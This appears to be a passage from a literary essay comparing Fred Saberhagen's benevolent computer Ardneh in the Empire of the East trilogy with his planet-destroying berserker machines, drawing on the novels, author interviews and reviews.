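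The religion is nevertheless fairly faithful to Ardneh's other wish, that people should not become dependent. Because their god is dead and can't send visions or give orders, the priests of the White Temple have to run their own hospitals, whereas the West needed Ardneh to plan its war. The priests also copy Ardneh's concern for people, which is the better half of its example, and nobody seems to have made a doctrine out of its secrecy or its willingness to risk other people's lives.

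Jason Farley, a Goodreads reader who liked *Ardneh's Sword*, takes Saberhagen to believe that people cannot recover from the disaster of modernity until they learn to worship again, even if they begin as pagans. The White Temple partly supports this reading, but the same revival also produced the Red and Blue Temples, which make people worse.

Saberhagen's Emperor makes it hard to praise worship without reservation. Most people regard this wandering figure in grey as a clown or a fairy tale, but according to *Swords' Bible*, he is an aspect of the Creator of the universe. People therefore pray to Ardneh, a computer that no longer exists, while laughing at the one being who might deserve their prayers. Allbery was disappointed that the last novel explained almost nothing about the Emperor, one of his two favourite characters.

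The suits count against Ardneh more than the religion does. People chose to put them on a thousand years later, though probably without understanding that choice, and Ardneh could not have predicted a game with swords so far in the future. But it had seen one untested defence remake the world, and it still left another where strangers could find it. Rolf was there to do Ardneh's repairs before the last battle, and he could perhaps have dismantled the suits too.

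The best defence of Ardneh's decision to leave the suits intact is that demons were still at large. Destroying the suits would have left later generations without a weapon they might desperately need, and Ardneh knew it would not be there to make another. Leaving them was a gamble on the character of whoever found them, and it turned out badly for Jord and the other smiths.

How much this should count against Ardneh also depends on the weight a reader gives a book written so long after the others. In Saberhagen's novels published before 2006, Ardneh plays no part in creating the gods, and the fact sheet attributes their creation only to the human unconscious. The later explanation does make the gods' carelessness look inherited from Ardneh. They release twelve swords without working out what these could do to them, much as Ardneh left behind a few dozen suits.

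## Ardneh and the berserkers compared

Ardneh and the berserkers of Saberhagen's best-known series are both dangerous machines left over from forgotten wars. The berserkers are enormous automated warships from a conflict between two alien races, and they roam the galaxy destroying all life. Ardneh, by contrast, is a computer that dies to save people. Despite this difference, the machines have a good deal in common, and Saberhagen's remarks about the berserkers point to something other than Ardneh as their counterpart in the trilogy.

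### A menace for a puzzle story

In Schweitzer's (1979) interview, *Speaking with Fred Saberhagan*, Saberhagen said the berserker series began when he was halfway through a short story, in which the hero would solve a problem with elementary game theory, and noticed that he had no suitable menace. He said the idea of a huge robot warship that had been destroying planets for generations came from his subconscious.

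*Without a Thought* (Saberhagen, 1963), printed in the magazine *If* in January 1963 as "Fortress Ship", pits three small human ships against a berserker almost as wide as New Jersey. Only two have arrived, and they have to hold it off until the third comes. The berserker has a weapon that, for up to two hours, leaves any human or electronic brain unable to plan and unaware that anything is wrong. It offers a pilot, Del Murray, a simplified game of checkers by radio and promises not to kill him "right away" if he plays well. Del's commander guesses that the game is a test, and that the berserker will attack once it is sure the weapon has scrambled Del's mind.

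Del gets his pet to play for him. Newton, a doglike alien, can follow instructions but cannot reason, so Del prepares a couple of hundred small boxes, each with a diagram of one position on the lid and coloured beads inside. Newton finds the box that matches the board, draws a bead without looking and makes the move of that colour. After each defeat he throws away the beads he used. This removes the bad moves, and in a few hours Newton is playing perfectly, although nobody in the cabin understands the game. The third ship then arrives and the humans destroy the berserker.

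Frederik Pohl, who edited *If*, liked the machine better than the story and asked for more. The idea had at least one close precedent. SF Encyclopedia's *Berserkers* points to Theodore Sturgeon's "There Is No Defense" (1948), which also features a relic of an old interstellar war, programmed to wipe out organic life.

Saberhagen worked out the berserkers' history after the first story, which mentions only "long-dead masters" and unknown empires. In 1997 he told Rand that one of two warring races had invented a machine to kill everything in the enemy's territory. Its makers "couldn't turn it off", or did not know how, and it destroyed both races before moving on across the galaxy. Saberhagen compared the idea to Frankenstein's monster.

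### Two series in the same years

Saberhagen was writing both series at once, so Ardneh does not represent a later change of mind about machines. The first berserker collection came out in 1967, and *The Broken Lands*, the first book of the trilogy, followed in 1968. *Brother Assassin*, a berserker book, appeared in 1969, between the trilogy's first and second volumes. In 1979 Ace published the rewritten *Empire of the East* and two berserker books, *Berserker Man* and *The Ultimate Enemy*.

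Saberhagen may not have decided in 1968 that Ardneh was a computer, since he revealed this only in the third novel. But even if the benevolent computer dates from 1973, ten years after the first berserker, Saberhagen continued to write about the murderous berserkers until *Rogue Berserker* in 2005.

### Orders that outlast the people who gave them

ARDNEH's builders expected a war and thought about what people would need afterwards. The makers of the berserker in *Without a Thought* wanted "a random factor" that they could release among the enemy to do whatever damage it could. They seem to have given no thought to what it would do after they had won.

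The Change was supposed to be temporary but, like the berserkers, it was a wartime measure that escaped its makers' control and went on affecting people who had no part in the war. In that respect, it resembles the berserkers more than Ardneh does.

Both machines keep following their orders after their makers are gone. The berserkers' order to destroy anything that lives does not mention an enemy or the end of the war, so it still applies when both sides are dead, and a berserker has work to do as long as anything is alive. ARDNEH's job was to restore a particular country, which no longer existed. To continue, Ardneh presumably had to work out what restoration could mean for peasants who had never heard of a National Executive Headquarters. Its job could also end, because people who had recovered would no longer need a machine to direct their recovery.

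A berserker can change almost everything about how it fights. Humans in the first story believe that the random decay of atoms in a block deep inside it determines its tactics, so that no opponent can predict them even in theory. The berserker has also learned a human language, and centuries of damage may have made it wary. But the randomness affects only its methods, and whatever it offers or pretends, it will eventually try to kill everything it meets.

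The berserker's unpredictability sometimes makes it miss a victory. When the mind weapon first disables Del, the berserker passes up an attack that would certainly have succeeded, perhaps because Newton's flying has fooled it or because it is avoiding the obvious move. Ardneh, by contrast, beats Orcus and the Emperor by predicting what they will do, and its plan would fail if either behaved at random.

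There is little evidence that Ardneh, though conscious, was any freer than a berserker to choose another purpose. Its builders programmed it to help people and it did so until it died, as would a machine that could not abandon that purpose. Saberhagen calls the berserker's war on life "unconscious", though he also describes the berserker as "in some electrical way conscious" of its own damage.

Ardneh does show judgement in interpreting its purpose. Helping people recover their technology without becoming dependent on it is a subtler aim than getting the machines running again. This judgement may be the most independence a reader can claim for Ardneh. Berserkers can be clever in how they pursue their aim, but they show no similar subtlety in interpreting it.

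### Rolf and the goodlife

Ardneh and the berserkers both use people. The berserkers call those who serve them "goodlife" and everyone else "badlife". Saberhagen introduced the first term in his story "Goodlife", published in December 1963. Black Gate's *G.W. Thomas on Fred Saberhagen's Berserkers* recounts that a berserker has kept the title character since he was a small child and taught him to hate humans, but he sympathizes with two new captives, a man and a woman.

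Baen's 1974 story *Wings Out of Shadow* has a more willing servant. Berserkers have boarded a warship that was protecting the *Hope*, a huge vessel full of refugees. A ragged man called Greenleaf takes charge of a surviving historian, Ian Malori, and tells him that governments and corporations use people up and drop them, but the machines reward a useful servant with a quick, clean death. "All they want is for us to die, not suffer," he says. Then he questions Malori and kicks him in the stomach for lying. He also thinks finding a cooperative prisoner will help his career.

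The berserker is in one respect more open with Greenleaf than Ardneh is with Rolf. Greenleaf knows what he works for and how the job will end, while Rolf crosses a desert for a being he believes is something like a god. But berserkers deceive people when it suits them. The one in "Goodlife" has twisted a child's mind, and the checkers match was a trap.

The more important difference is what the helpers are working towards. Rolf's errands serve people like him, and he would probably have agreed to most of them if Ardneh had explained. Greenleaf is helping to exterminate his own species, and all he gets in exchange is a delay in his own death.

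Greenleaf's plan for the captured ship uncomfortably resembles Ardneh's conduct in the trilogy. He wants to send the nine small fighters still aboard against the *Hope* ahead of the berserkers. He compares them to the auxiliaries whom ancient generals drove in front of their trusted troops, to die first and to be killed if they tried to retreat. Ardneh let Duncan's soldiers fight for a position it meant to lose, but unlike those generals, it told them to retreat while some were still alive.

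Berserkers can also bargain. In "Some Events at the Templar Radiant", a badly damaged berserker offers a physicist named Sabel information "in return for lives to be destroyed". Sabel wants its memories of an astronomical object to fill a gap of several hundred years in the records, and he has a cage of laboratory animals waiting in the next room. The berserker still follows its order to kill when it can hardly fight, and a scientist with an ordinary professional interest is ready to help it.

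Rolf repairs Ardneh by fitting a missing part, whereas a young captive in *The Later Tales* is afraid of becoming a part in a berserker's computer. A berserker has taken over the human transport he is on and keeps its prisoners like well-fed cattle, and he has heard that berserkers wire half-living human brains into their computers. These rumours are only horror stories, but they show what people expect from such a master.

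### What each will give up

A willingness to be destroyed does not make a machine kind, so Ardneh's sacrifice of its life for others does not settle the comparison. The makers of the first berserker built it to be expendable, and the pack chasing the *Hope* has already lost many of its number without turning back. If a berserker could kill a whole planet by blowing itself up, it would presumably do so.

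The way each machine treats people it no longer needs is better evidence. A berserker keeps a servant alive only while the servant is useful, as Greenleaf cheerfully admits. Near the end of the trilogy, Ardneh has no further use for Rolf, Catherine or Duncan's surviving soldiers, but it sends them to safety, evidently because it cares whether they live. Doing so does not help its plan, since the Eastern army would have broken into the bunker whether they stayed or not.

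A good aim does not guarantee such care. SF Encyclopedia counts the Inhibitors, machines in Alastair Reynolds's novels, among the berserkers' descendants and notes that their very long-term plan "may even be ultimately benevolent". Such machines could destroy life as berserkers do, but for benevolent reasons like Ardneh's. Ardneh's gamble with Orcus, which endangered everyone on Earth, is a mild case of the same problem.

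### Demons, not technology

Saberhagen did not think the berserkers were mainly about machines. When Schweitzer suggested that they dramatised runaway technology and asked whether he feared it, Saberhagen answered that he did not think they "really represent technology". He said that being technological perhaps made them seem more real than living beings or demons would, but that with four billion people on the planet "we need a lot of technology to survive". Schweitzer then asked whether they were modern demons, and Saberhagen agreed that "demons might be closer to the idea".

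This is a fairly weak endorsement of someone else's phrase, although Saberhagen had mentioned demons a moment earlier. The interview appeared in the summer of 1979, a few months before the rewritten *Empire of the East*, so he may have been thinking of demons because of the book. But the fiction supports him. In *Wings Out of Shadow*, human pilots fight in a kind of dream, because only the subconscious is fast enough, and each sees the enemy as a private nightmare. Malori sees the berserker as a priest with burning eyes, damning him from a deformed pulpit. Other pilots see a beast, a devil or a god.

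If the berserkers are demons in metal, their closest counterpart in the trilogy is Orcus, the demon that was once a nuclear bomb. Like them, Orcus is a weapon that outlived its war and went on harming people who had nothing to do with that war. On this reading, Ardneh's last battle is a fight between a good machine and something very like a berserker.

The match is far from exact. Orcus founded an empire and needs living subjects, whereas a successful berserker would leave nobody to rule. Demons also enjoy their victims' pain, while berserkers, if Greenleaf is right, have no interest in suffering, although SF Encyclopedia calls them "implacably life-hating". Orcus is cruel in a way that people can recognise, and it can be tempted, tricked and frightened. Del's opponent is more alien, and Saberhagen writes that men "could never frighten this enemy, as it frightened them".

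The berserkers can also reasonably be read as expressing a common fear of machines, since they are computers whose makers lost control of them. SF Encyclopedia's entry on Saberhagen describes the series as a set of sophisticated examinations of "the Man-Machine conflict". But the same entry also calls the berserkers a modernised version of the alien monster, which makes them more like demons.

The first berserker story does not divide people neatly from machines. Del survives because he builds a crude learning machine out of boxes and beads, and it keeps working when his own brain fails. *Wings Out of Shadow* opens with the thought that "machines of great power may hand on good", which would suit Ardneh. In that story, Malori brings computer models of dead military commanders, which the defenders hope to put in charge of their fighters.

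Skulls in the Stars' *Fred Saberhagen's Berserker* (2017) finds the early stories optimistic because human bravery, ingenuity, compassion and selflessness are a match for the machines. Ardneh has most of these virtues, while Greenleaf has very few. The main division in both series seems to be between those who protect life and those who destroy it, with people and machines on each side.

Saberhagen's later comments don't change this much. He told Rand that "off and on, I'm a technophobe", but the examples he gave in the interview were everyday annoyances. A computer had scrambled his paragraphs, his modem acted up for days if he checked his e-mail, and a fire-fighting robot at a convention in Albuquerque had targeted him and wet his shoes. He could find these things infuriating and still think, as he had in 1979, that humanity needs technology.

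Ardneh does not come up in Rand's interview with Saberhagen, or in Saberhagen's answers to Schweitzer about what the berserkers meant. The contrast between them is therefore the reader's inference, a natural one since he was writing about both at the same time, but nothing in either interview suggests that he created Ardneh as an answer to the berserkers. He also told Rand that he did not set out to teach moral lessons. Many readers have probably met only one of the two. A commenter on Black Gate, for example, loved *Empire of the East* but never felt the urge to pick up a berserker book.

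### The monsters he let off

Ardneh also has something in common with the villains Saberhagen rehabilitated. In *The Dracula Tape* (1975), the vampire uses a taped interview to refute Bram Stoker's account of him. *The Frankenstein Papers* (1986) makes the monster a stranded alien, and *The White Bull* (1988) gives the Minotaur an alien father. Saberhagen told Rand that he usually presented Dracula as Dracula sees himself, and sometimes wondered whether he had made him "too much of a nice guy".

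Ardneh came before all of these characters and differs from them somewhat, because it had no bad reputation for Saberhagen to correct. The trilogy introduces it as a legend on the rebels' side and only later reveals that it is a military computer. But Saberhagen had already made this type of machine terrifying in his berserker stories, and he gave Ardneh good intentions, so his habit of recasting villains sympathetically may have started here.

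Saberhagen did not redeem the berserkers as a whole, even though he had compared them to Frankenstein's monster, whom he had already redeemed. One reason may be that he liked the series for being open-ended. Characters could come and go and each story could visit a different world, "except the Berserkers are still the same, basically, when you show up there". If they had reformed, he would have lost the one thing that held the stories together. He needed Ardneh for only three books, so he could let it explain itself and die.
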